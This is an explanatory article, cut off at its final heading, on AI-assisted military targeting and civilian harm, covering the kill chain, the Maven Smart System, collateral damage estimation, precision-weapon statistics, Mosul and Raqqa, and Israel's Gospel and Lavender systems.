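# AI-assisted targeting and precision weapons: civilian harm, outside scrutiny and accountability for strikes

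## How does a strike get from data to target, and where does AI enter?

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and how. In a modern air campaign, analysts study satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications. They write up a building or vehicle as a possible target, check it against lists of protected places, estimate the harm to people nearby and pass the file to a commander, who approves or refuses the strike. Over the past decade, the armed forces of the United States, Israel and Ukraine, among others, have brought artificial intelligence into this work, while guided weapons have made it routine to hit the specific building identified in the file.

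Supporters argue that better information spares civilians because fewer wrong places end up on the target list. A further argument is that precision also exposes harm, because a government can hardly blame a stray missile for deaths when the missile landed exactly where its crew aimed. Exposure can mean scrutiny, in which people outside the chain of command gather and publish facts about a strike. Accountability also requires an answerable party to explain the strike, accept responsibility, and bear consequences or make amends. Reporters may establish whose missile hit a house, and even the part number on a fragment, but still get no explanation from anyone who ordered the strike.

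### Guidance, decision support and autonomy

Arguments about "AI weapons" often run together technologies that do different jobs.

A precision-guided weapon is a bomb, missile or drone that steers itself, or that an operator steers, to a chosen point. A satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates its crew gives it, whether they are those of a bunker or a clinic. Some Ukrainian attack drones use a camera instead. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and marks a vehicle on the screen. AI software on board then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone over the last stretch, where Russian jamming would otherwise cut off the pilot's control. The AI is used to reach a target that a person has already chosen.

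An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people, who then decide whether to strike. Ukraine's DELTA system includes one that marks tanks, guns and other equipment in drone video. According to *What is the kill chain*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a human still decides whether to open fire.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The land mine is an old, crude example. In *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026), Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, says that a mine in the ground cannot tell friend from foe. Ross Coffman, a retired general, gave Schogol a newer example, a weapon that fires by itself when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement. He says America's adversaries are developing such weapons.

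A software update can move a weapon across these boundaries. With the same airframe, the Ukrainian drone would be an autonomous weapon if it picked its own vehicle after launch. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. That distinction is reasonable, but it can make decision support look more harmless than it is. Brian Hudson, in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that software can influence who dies without firing a weapon, because it affects which places rank highest on a list and which facts the officer never sees. The House Armed Services Committee has moved some way towards this view in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that materially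 influence target development, the choice of weapon and recommendations to engage.

### What the law requires

The law of war places three duties on the people who attack, whatever software they use. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

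*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that a later version has since replaced, defined feasible precautions as those that are practicable given the information reasonably available at the time. Under that definition, a force with better information can feasibly check more, so technology may raise the legal standard as well as help to meet it. Allies disagree on some details of how the legal duties fit together. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) covered distinction and minimising civilian harm in a single passage, and the United States entered a reservation, taking the view that the obligation to minimise the risk of collateral damage comes from proportionality.

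### Finding and fixing a target

Soldiers call the sequence from detection to impact the kill chain, and they usually divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, staff complete most of the paperwork on a planned target beforehand, then go through the six steps during the operation to confirm it. When a target appears without warning, they must do the paperwork and the six steps together, to the same general standard but often in less detail.

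A sample target card that Van Hoofstat (2017) made up for training slides shows roughly what the process has to produce. The target is an enemy headquarters in a scenario that involves Tripoli. The card lists a weapon (the Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb), a purpose (to weaken the enemy's command) and the kinds of intelligence used (human sources and intercepted signals). It also gives a collateral damage level of 5, the highest, and figures of 250 for D and 12 for N. These are evidently the expected casualties by day and by night, since the card permits only a night attack.

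To *find* something like this headquarters, analysts used to watch video and compare photographs by eye. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that they left much of what they collected unexamined. Object-detection software now does part of this work. It learns from a large number of images in which people have labelled objects, then picks out similar shapes in new footage. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine has given developers 5 million labelled frames from combat missions. It says that the resulting software analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70 per cent of enemy military equipment in real time. The ministry gives no rate of false detections, which is the more important figure for civilians. Software can recognise a tank by its shape, but a headquarters may look like any other office block, which is presumably why Van Hoofstat's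 card relies on informants and intercepts.

*Fixing* a target means establishing what and where it is. US doctrine requires a positive identification, for example from visual recognition or electronic signals, and a location accurate enough for the weapon. Software helps by combining data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System, the main US targeting platform, merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Agreement among several sources is good evidence of where a building is. Establishing that a headquarters still occupies it requires recent data, and the merged picture can hide differences in the sources' age.

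### The database, the no-strike list and vetting

Once someone proposes a target, US staff open an electronic folder for its intelligence, planning and legal information. The folder refers to an entry in a national database. Under the 2015 instruction, each entry for a facility carried an identification number, coordinates and a five-digit code for its use, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49610 for a primary or secondary school.

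A no-strike list is a register of places that forces may not attack. Staff produced the first draft by searching the database for the codes that mark protected sites. A school coded as a barracks, or with no entry of its own, would therefore not turn up in the search, and someone would have to notice it another way. The Joint Chiefs tried to close this gap for civilian sites inside military bases by requiring staff to outline each one as a separate facility and assume it was protected until they had confirmed otherwise.

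A protected site, such as a school, may lose its protection and become a lawful target if the enemy stores weapons there. The regional commander, or an officer acting for the commander, then had to approve the site's removal from the no-strike list, and staff added a second, "hostile" code to its record. Commanders could skip this procedure when troops were taking fire from the site, or when intelligence confirmed its military use and the strike could not wait. Before any attack, staff had to compare the target with the latest version of the list.

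Imagery for the collateral damage estimate also had to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a commander granted a waiver and intelligence showed no sign of change nearby. But according to a footnote, the rule set no schedule for updating the database, so a target's folder could contain a recent photograph and a description that was years out of date.

Target vetting is a check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, but it is optional under the 2018 doctrine. A commander asks the intelligence agencies for it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may serve civilians as well as the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reasoned that vetting every target would overload the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. The weakness is that vetting begins only if someone already suspects a problem, and even then the agencies' answer does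 not restrict the commander's authority to strike. The next step, validation, is a check that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law and the rules of engagement, but a target can pass it on the basis of a wrong description.

*Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew attention to a 230-page Pentagon manual on developing targets. The manual includes a warning, in bold type, that carelessness could have strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies.

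### Tracking the target and estimating the harm

*Tracking* a vehicle means keeping it in view; if the operators lose it, they go back to fixing its position. For a building, tracking mostly means learning who comes and goes, and when. The figures "250" for the day and "12" for the night depend on that knowledge. Video analysis can help follow objects, but a count of arrivals does not show who the visitors are.

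In the step that soldiers call *target*, people choose a weapon and a plan and seek approval. Planners used to match targets with aircraft and bombs by hand. Maven can now propose the unit best placed to strike, the munition and the direction of attack. Since late 2024 it has also included a large language model, a kind of AI that reads and produces text. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic importance. Besides the risk that image recognition mistakes one object for another, there is now a risk that a language model condensing a report drops the sentence in which an analyst expressed doubt.

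The collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm that a strike will cause, also belongs to this step. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's method of 2015, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the work can stop. If there are some, the analyst goes up a level, and each level allows a smaller area in return for tighter restrictions on the attack:

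- Level 1 assumes almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US arsenal.
- Level 2 narrows the choice to guided munitions.
- Level 3 considers particular weapons and fuzes.
- Level 4 takes account of how nearby buildings are constructed, and requires the warhead to burst inside the target or below ground.
- Level 5 accepts that civilians remain within reach and estimates how many the strike will kill or injure, using tables of population density.

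Van Hoofstat's slides give distances of 500, 200, 100 and 20 metres for the first four levels. People beyond these distances can still be harmed. Through level 3, the standard is that an unprotected person standing in the open has a less than 10 per cent chance of serious wounds.

The radius includes an allowance for inaccuracy, which combines two errors:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

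Delivery error is the radius around the aim point within which 90 per cent of the weapons should land. Location error is the corresponding uncertainty about where the target is. If the delivery error is 6 metres and the location error is 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. A better guidance system reduces the delivery error but not the location error.

Neither term covers the possibility that the building has been misidentified in the file. The method's first question is whether the target has been positively identified, but the analyst only confirms that somebody has done so. The method then goes into great detail about blast and fragments, even though the Joint Chiefs reported in a footnote that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. A smaller gap is that the method leaves out secondary explosions, which matter a good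 deal if the target is an ammunition store.

In 2015 the analyst compared the level 5 figure with a casualty cutoff for the operation. If the figure was higher, the decision went up the chain of command, in some cases to the president. The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without a cutoff, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon says that its estimates are rigorous and that it updates the method regularly.

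### Engaging and assessing

In the *engage* step, a commander gives the order and a crew launches the weapon, while staff keep watching for changes that should stop the attack. After launch, the weapon's guidance system steers it. In the last step, *assess*, staff judge whether the strike destroyed the target, whether the munition worked, what collateral damage it did and whether to strike again. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Mistakes in the assessment can therefore affect which targets are chosen next.

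### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017, during the first Trump administration, with the narrower purpose of detecting, tagging and tracking objects in footage from surveillance aircraft and satellites. Google was an early contractor, but after thousands of its employees protested, it announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. The work continued without it. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) describes how the Pentagon began dividing the project around 2022, mainly between its digital and AI office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The agency's share became a programme in its own right, also called Maven. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that the company Palantir supplies and officers see on their screens.

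Palantir's first five-year contract for the platform, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million. It was meant to give thousands of users at five US commands access to the system, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon 2024). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every regional and functional command had the system, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government 2026). The number of users then doubled during the war with Iran, in which US forces struck some 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) reports Pentagon figures of about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September.

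The language model added to the platform in 2024 was Anthropic's Claude. The government has since barred Anthropic from supplying the military, after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has replaced it with OpenAI and others. Palantir's position has become more secure. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September, with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that this is as permanent as a Pentagon programme can be.

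Permanent status may bring some order to Maven. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that the armed services had not set up formal training for the platform because it lacked that status. She also thinks it grew so fast because it had so little structure to hold it back. A former senior defence official was more concerned that Maven might turn from an information system, which can propose targets for people to review, into a command system, which could run the targeting itself. The official called that difference "a big deal".

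Scrutiny is limited because the Pentagon would not say whether Maven is to be the centre of its planned command network and declined to explain the transfer between agencies, citing operational security. In Foreign Policy In Focus, Hudson describes a separate obstacle to accountability: Palantir can say that it only supplies the platform, the Pentagon that the software only supports decisions, and the operator that the data arrived already ranked.

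## Does hitting the aim point more accurately mean fewer civilian deaths?

Guidance prevents the deaths that a stray bomb would have caused. How much this helps depends on how many civilians die for other reasons. The toll of an air campaign depends on four factors: the number of strikes, the chance that the target is wrong, the chance that the weapon misses, and the harm that a correct hit does to people nearby. One way to combine them is:

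expected deaths = N × [w × D(wrong) + (1 − w) × (m × D(miss) + (1 − m) × D(hit))]

N is the number of strikes, w is the chance that the target is wrong, and m is the chance that the weapon misses a correct target. Each D is the average number of civilians who die in the corresponding event.

Better guidance lowers m. It can also lower D(hit), since planners who trust a weapon to land close to the aim point can choose a smaller warhead. It has no effect on w. N may rise if commanders use the new accuracy to attack places they would otherwise have left alone.

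### Fewer misses

Engineers usually describe accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of a weapon's shots land. Suppose that a weapon's errors follow a bell curve centred on the aim point, with the same spread σ in every direction. The chance of landing farther away than a distance r is then e^(−r²/2σ²). By definition this chance is one half when r equals the CEP, which allows σ to drop out:

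chance of landing farther than r = 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Suppose r is 30 metres, perhaps the distance from a command post to the flats across the road. With a CEP of 60 metres, the chance of a weapon landing more than 30 metres from the aim point is 0.5^0.25, or about 84 per cent. With a CEP of 10 metres, it is 0.5^9, or about 0.2 per cent. A sixfold improvement in CEP therefore makes these misses more than 400 times rarer.

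The formula assumes that the guidance works. *Precision-Guided Munitions* (Hoehn, 2021), a briefing for the US Congress, cites an Air Force study of more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs that US forces used in 1972. Of these, 5,107 hit directly and another 4,000 had a CEP of 25 feet. That leaves roughly 1,400, about one in eight. Some of them presumably lost their guidance altogether, and a weapon's CEP gives little idea of where such a bomb will land.

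Suppose, using invented numbers, that a force carries out 100 strikes and one target in ten is wrong. Five civilians die in each strike on a wrong target, three in each strike that misses a correct target and one in each that hits it. If 84 per cent of the weapons miss, the expected toll is about 291. If 0.2 per cent miss, it is about 140. In this example, guidance saves about 150 lives, but the share of deaths caused by strikes on wrong targets rises from 17 to 36 per cent. That share could be higher still, because a guided bomb aimed at the wrong house is also more likely to hit it.

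### The record since 1991

In the Second World War, according to Hoehn, US bomber crews put 16 per cent of their bombs within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of the target. Current guided weapons reportedly land within about 3 metres. CNA, a US research organisation, calculated that 60 per cent of the laser-guided bombs aimed at bridges in the 1991 Gulf War hit them, compared with fewer than one in 14 unguided bombs. At those rates, a crew would need on average fewer than two guided bombs per hit, or more than 14 unguided ones, of which more than 13 would miss.

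Guided weapons rose from 8 per cent of the munitions used in 1991 to 29 per cent in Kosovo, 60 per cent in Afghanistan in 2001 and 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003, according to a 2024 RUSI Journal article by Amos Fox, a former planning officer in the campaign against Islamic State. Between 2015 and 2017, coalition aircraft used almost 100,000 weapons against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and Hoehn reports that nearly all were guided.

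The humanitarian case for this change is good, because fewer bombs fall for each target destroyed and each can be smaller. Blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so halving that amount shortens the radius by about a fifth and shrinks the affected area by more than a third. If someone walks into view, the crew can also steer a laser-guided bomb towards open ground, provided they notice in time. They usually can't do this with a bomb guided to fixed satellite coordinates. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* treats precision and a clearer view of the battlefield as practical ways to take the precautions the law requires.

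Advocates of air power often make stronger claims. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one stealth aircraft in the Gulf War could do with two laser-guided bombs what had taken 1,000 sorties in the Second World War. But *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, matched strike records with damage assessments and found that targets judged successfully destroyed had received, on average, more than 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. This was partly because commanders lacked timely damage reports and sent aircraft back to targets that might already have been destroyed.

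Another article in Air & Space Forces Magazine points to the steep fall in civilian casualties since the Second World War. Accuracy accounts for only part of that fall, because the air forces of the 1940s often bombed cities deliberately. Comparisons between recent wars are less favorable to precision weapons. Conetta (2002), in *Operation Enduring Freedom*, found a higher rate of civilian bombing casualties in Afghanistan than in the Kosovo campaign two years earlier, although the share of munitions that were guided had doubled. Guidance did not necessarily make matters worse, since the two wars also differed in their targets and in the quality of the intelligence, but the comparison shows that other factors can outweigh a large improvement in accuracy.

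### The wrong target

GAO reports that pilots in 1991 often could not tell whether an object on their screen was a tank or a truck. Sensors are much better now, but identifying people is harder than identifying vehicles. In April 2003, US aircraft hit the house of Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official known as "Chemical Ali", with two satellite-guided bombs, but he survived. Weeks earlier, they had struck a farm where intelligence suggested Saddam Hussein was hiding, but he was not there. Fox counts 13 senior Iraqis whom US forces tried to kill from the air in those weeks. They killed none of them, and more than 100 civilians died in the attempts.

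Software that picks out fighters from a population faces a further problem, which is that most people are not fighters. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 100,000 people live in a district and 1,000 of them are fighters. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags:

- 900 of the 1,000 fighters
- 990 of the 99,000 other people

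That makes 1,890 people, 52 per cent of whom are not fighters. An officer who knew only that the software correctly identified 99 per cent of civilians might expect one name in a hundred to be wrong.

The result depends heavily on how common fighters are. With 10,000 fighters, the same classifier would flag 9,000 of them and 900 other people, so 9 per cent of the list would be wrong. Software that performs well on a population with many fighters can therefore do badly when an army extends it to a whole city. The meaning of a published error rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. The 10 per cent that journalists reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected militants, would be far worse as a share of all the civilians it had scanned than as a share of the people on the list.

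A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. If another system with the same error rates but different evidence examined the 1,890 people, it would flag 810 fighters and only about 10 others. But two systems that rely on records of the same mobile phone are not independent. If a fighter has given the phone to his brother, both systems will flag the brother, and their agreement will make the mistaken identification look more reliable.

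None of this appears in a weapon's CEP, although misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents by the Joint Chiefs' own account.

### More strikes

A campaign can harm more civilians even if each strike harms fewer, because the force may strike more often. If harm per strike halves but the number of strikes triples, total harm rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). A force that carries out k times as many strikes must cut harm per strike to below 1/k of its old level to reduce total harm.

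AI makes this a practical concern because it can relieve the shortage of targets that used to limit how much an air force could bomb. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* says that Israeli systems identified as many targets in one month as had previously taken a year. If every target led to a strike, the harm per strike would have to fall by about 92 per cent to keep the monthly toll unchanged. The essay argues that the faster pace tends to increase the harm per strike, because analysts have less time to verify each target and are more likely to accept evidence that fits what they already believe. It treats AI as amplifying existing failures, not as their original cause.

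A faster campaign might, however, be a shorter one with no more strikes in total, which would be a real benefit. Fox says that history offers no example of precision strikes bringing a war to a timely end. That is a sweeping claim, but his explanation for why they may fail to do so, which he calls the precision paradox, is plausible. An accurate strike often does not achieve its purpose, so the attacker strikes again, and the harm around each hit accumulates. In Mosul, Islamic State fighters dug tunnels between buildings. When a bomb hit the right house, which would count as a success on a measure of accuracy, survivors moved to another one and the coalition began again there.

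### Mosul and Raqqa

The battles for these two cities, which Islamic State held until 2017, are the main evidence for the charge that precision weapons made armed forces more willing to attack cities. Politicians had great faith in the weapons' precision. Michael Fallon, then Britain's defence secretary, told the BBC in 2015 that the Brimstone missile "eliminates civilian casualties because it's so precise".

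In Mosul, the US-led coalition fired more than 29,000 munitions between October 2016 and July 2017. The Associated Press estimated that all sides killed between 9,000 and 11,000 civilians, and held coalition or Iraqi forces responsible for at least a third of the deaths. *Death in the city* (2018), by Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, compares the number of munitions the coalition fired each month with the minimum number of deaths that local reports blamed on it. The June figures here are calculated from Airwars' percentage changes, and the last column is calculated by division.

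| Month in 2017 | Munitions fired | Deaths alleged | Deaths per 100 munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,500 | 1,308 | 24 |
| April | 3,400 | 743 | 22 |
| May | 3,400 | 740 | 22 |
| June | about 4,100 | about 870 | 21 |
| July | 1,113 | 796 | 72 |

For four months, alleged deaths rose and fell with the number of munitions. In July, alleged deaths per munition more than tripled. By then the fighting had reached the last, densely packed blocks of the Old City, and witnesses found it harder to tell whose shells were landing. Iraqi police were firing improvised rockets into the same streets. The table includes deaths that the coalition may not have caused. Airwars attributed only 1,066 to 1,579 deaths to the coalition over the whole battle, though it considered even that range a probable underestimate. The pattern suggests that the volume of fire and the density of the population largely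 determined the toll.

A strike on a small target can kill many civilians. On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft attacked snipers on a roof in the al-Jadida district with a 500-pound delayed-fuse bomb, which the planners had chosen to limit the damage. The strike killed at least 105 civilians who were inside the building, where no one watching from above could see them.

The coalition fired at least 21,000 munitions into Raqqa, a smaller city, in under five months. Airwars' *Credibility Gap* (2018) estimates that coalition air and artillery strikes probably killed between 1,500 and 2,000 civilians there. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) later gave a figure of at least 1,600. A review for the Pentagon by the research organisation RAND found that the battle had destroyed about 60 to 80 per cent of the city, according to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*.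 RAND also concluded, in a passage Fox quotes, that the United States had shifted risk from its own personnel to the people of Raqqa by deploying few ground troops and relying on a local militia.

Raqqa is a less convincing case against guided weapons because so much of the fire there was unguided. A senior US serviceman said that the Marines alone had fired 30,000 artillery rounds, and Airwars judged from photographs that most of the shells were unguided. The air campaign is a better test. Airwars estimates that about 95 per cent of the coalition's air-dropped munitions were guided, against perhaps 5 per cent of Russia's in Syria. Yet it puts the coalition's civilian toll in Iraq and Syria at 6,250 to 9,600 deaths, close to local monitors' estimates of 7,000 to 11,000 for Russia in Syria. Airwars has no count of Russian munitions from which to work out deaths per bomb, so the totals could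 be similar simply because Russia dropped fewer bombs with worse aim.

Airwars suggests that precision may even increase harm overall, because armed forces become too confident about using explosives in crowded cities. Testing this would require knowing what the coalition would have done without guided weapons. It might have stayed out of Mosul or left the city under siege. It might also have used unguided bombs and heavier artillery, which would probably have killed many more civilians. Fox concedes that nobody can rerun the battles to find out. It is still reasonable to argue that precision enabled some of the attacks, since officials so often cited it when defending them.

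Decisions about who could approve a strike probably mattered as well. In December 2016 the Obama administration let officers further down the chain of command call in air strikes. The bombs were no less accurate than before, but Anand Gopal, a journalist investigating deaths in East Mosul with his colleague Azmat Khan, told Airwars that the number of cases changed "like night and day" within 15 days.

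### Putting a number on acceptable harm

Critics of collateral damage estimates argue that a number distorts the judgement of proportionality it is supposed to inform. Staff can estimate how many people will die, but they have no unit for measuring the military advantage those deaths must be weighed against. The 12 expected casualties on Van Hoofstat's target card might be defensible if the target were an enemy headquarters but not if it were a lone rifleman. According to the Arab Reform Initiative, proportionality is reduced to numbers in practice, although the principle depends on context.

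Until 2018, the Pentagon used casualty cutoffs, which in some operations reportedly reached 30 civilian deaths. People tend to judge later information by the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. With a cutoff of 30, an estimate of 29 can look acceptable before anyone has asked what the strike would achieve. The cutoff can also draw attention away from precautions, which the law requires in any case. If a night attack on a headquarters would harm 12 people and a daytime attack 250, the commander must choose the night attack if it is feasible, even if someone could argue that harming 250 was proportionate.

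An estimate's accuracy also depends on knowing who is inside the building. In March 2017 the coalition bombed a school near Raqqa. It told Human Rights Watch that it had attacked at night and had chosen the size and fuzing of the munitions to reduce the risk to civilians. A UN commission concluded that 150 civilians had died. Attacking at night protects pupils, but so many deaths at that hour imply that people were living in the building.

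Another objection is that planners assess strikes one at a time. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) reports RAND's finding that the coalition weighed the risk of casualties for each strike in Raqqa but largely ignored the long-term harm to the city. Every strike on a street might pass its own test even if together they destroyed the water supply and left survivors with nowhere to live.

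Armed forces still have reason to make forecasts, because a written estimate gives investigators something to compare with the outcome. The comparison works only if someone counts the dead. Most civilians killed in Mosul and Raqqa died inside buildings, and the coalition relied mainly on aerial video to assess the results. The retired British air marshal Greg Bagwell said, "We cannot see through rubble." If planners never learn about those deaths, they cannot correct a model that forecasts too few of them. Airwars urged Britain's Ministry of Defence to review the statistics behind its estimates for cities, where the ministry had hit almost 1,000 targets and acknowledged no civilian deaths.

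## What has happened to civilians where AI helped choose targets?

In Gaza and Somalia, recorded civilian deaths rose after armed forces began using AI on a large scale to find targets. Commanders had also loosened the rules for striking, which alone could have raised the toll. The United States also used AI in its 2026 war with Iran, but the official totals for that campaign include only targets and flights, so they don't show how many people died.

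### Gaza: the Gospel and the pace of bombing

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is an Israeli system that processes surveillance data and recommends buildings to attack. For *‘A mass assassination factory’*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They described four kinds of target in Gaza: ordinary military sites, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", such as high-rise blocks and public buildings. Three of them said the army hits power targets so that frightened civilians will put pressure on Hamas.

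Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. The magazine also collected the number of targets struck in each war. The last column here is calculated by division.

| War | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
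| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel was already using AI to produce targets in 2021, but it struck fewer targets per day that year than in 2012. The rate tripled only in 2023, after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October killed around 1,200 people in Israel and the army set out to destroy Hamas.

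AI probably mattered more for how long the bombing could last. Former officers said the air force ran out of targets with any military value after about three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it was still finding them after nearly two months. By mid-December it had struck more than 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). A broad definition of a target also kept the list long. The army classed 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets as power targets, a category people had chosen years before.

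### Lavender and its error rate

Lavender assesses people instead of buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), whose sources are six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the software gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns which characteristics known members share and looks for the same ones in everyone else. In a 2021 book about such systems, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave the examples of being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Officers then decide how high a score makes someone a potential target.

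Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a presentation by the unit's head of AI and concluded that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". Such software trains on people the army already suspects and a much larger group whose status nobody has established, with no set of confirmed civilians to learn from. If the army suspects some people by mistake, the software will flag others who resemble them. One of the magazine's sources said that the training data included civil defence workers, which made Lavender more likely to flag other civilians with similar patterns of communication.

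At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. The number changed with the cut-off score. An officer called B. said that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores.

The reported 10 per cent error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined several hundred randomly chosen names by hand and judged that Lavender had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence, and B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name.

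A random sample of 300 would put the true figure within about three or four percentage points of 90 per cent, so the sample was probably large enough. It is less clear what the sample measured, because affiliation with Hamas is a looser test than membership of its military wing, and Hamas also ran Gaza's police and ministries. Lowering the cut-off score adds less certain names, so the error rate probably rose on days when the army was short of targets. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 marked by mistake.

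### How many civilians each strike could kill

During the first weeks, the magazine's sources said, officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit began at 15, dropped to five after a week and later went up again. To kill some battalion and brigade commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. It authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's brigade in central Gaza.

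A separate New York Times investigation reached a similar figure for low-ranking targets. The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that immediately after the 7 October attack, Israel gave mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. In previous wars with Hamas the limit was often zero, sometimes five and rarely ten, according to The Jerusalem Post. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of Central Command.

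These limits matter more than Lavender's error rate. When the rules permit ten civilian deaths for each junior militant, most of the civilians die in strikes on correctly identified men. An officer called A. gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and Lavender is wrong about the marked man in ten of them. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Without those ten errors, the army would bomb 90 houses and kill 90 militants and 900 civilians. Civilian deaths would fall by 11 per cent, but civilians would still make up 91 per cent of the dead, compared with 92 per cent before.

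The army attacked many of these men at home because they were easiest to find there. A tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man's phone entered his house. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the air force then bombed that person's family. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function and warned that phone data alone cannot locate a person accurately enough for a strike. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families.

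AI-assisted targeting was not always paired with precision weapons. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the more expensive bombs, and that the unguided ones brought down the whole house. CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45 per cent of Israel's air-dropped munitions were unguided.

### Israel's denial

In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF, Israel's military, said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require an analyst to examine every target independently and staff to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It added that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. That claim is compatible with CNN's 45 per cent, but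 an average for the whole campaign does not show which bombs fell on junior militants.

The denial about prediction is hard to accept. Unit 8200's head of AI, in a presentation eight months before the war that Human Rights Watch studied, described machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. The claim about independent checks is harder to judge, because officers under pressure may not carry out an examination that a directive requires.

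The officers' testimony also has weaknesses. All six are anonymous, and their accounts of timing conflict. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. If both are right, Lavender's lists contributed less to the worst weeks of bombing than the investigation implies. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used any of these tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

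### The leaked database

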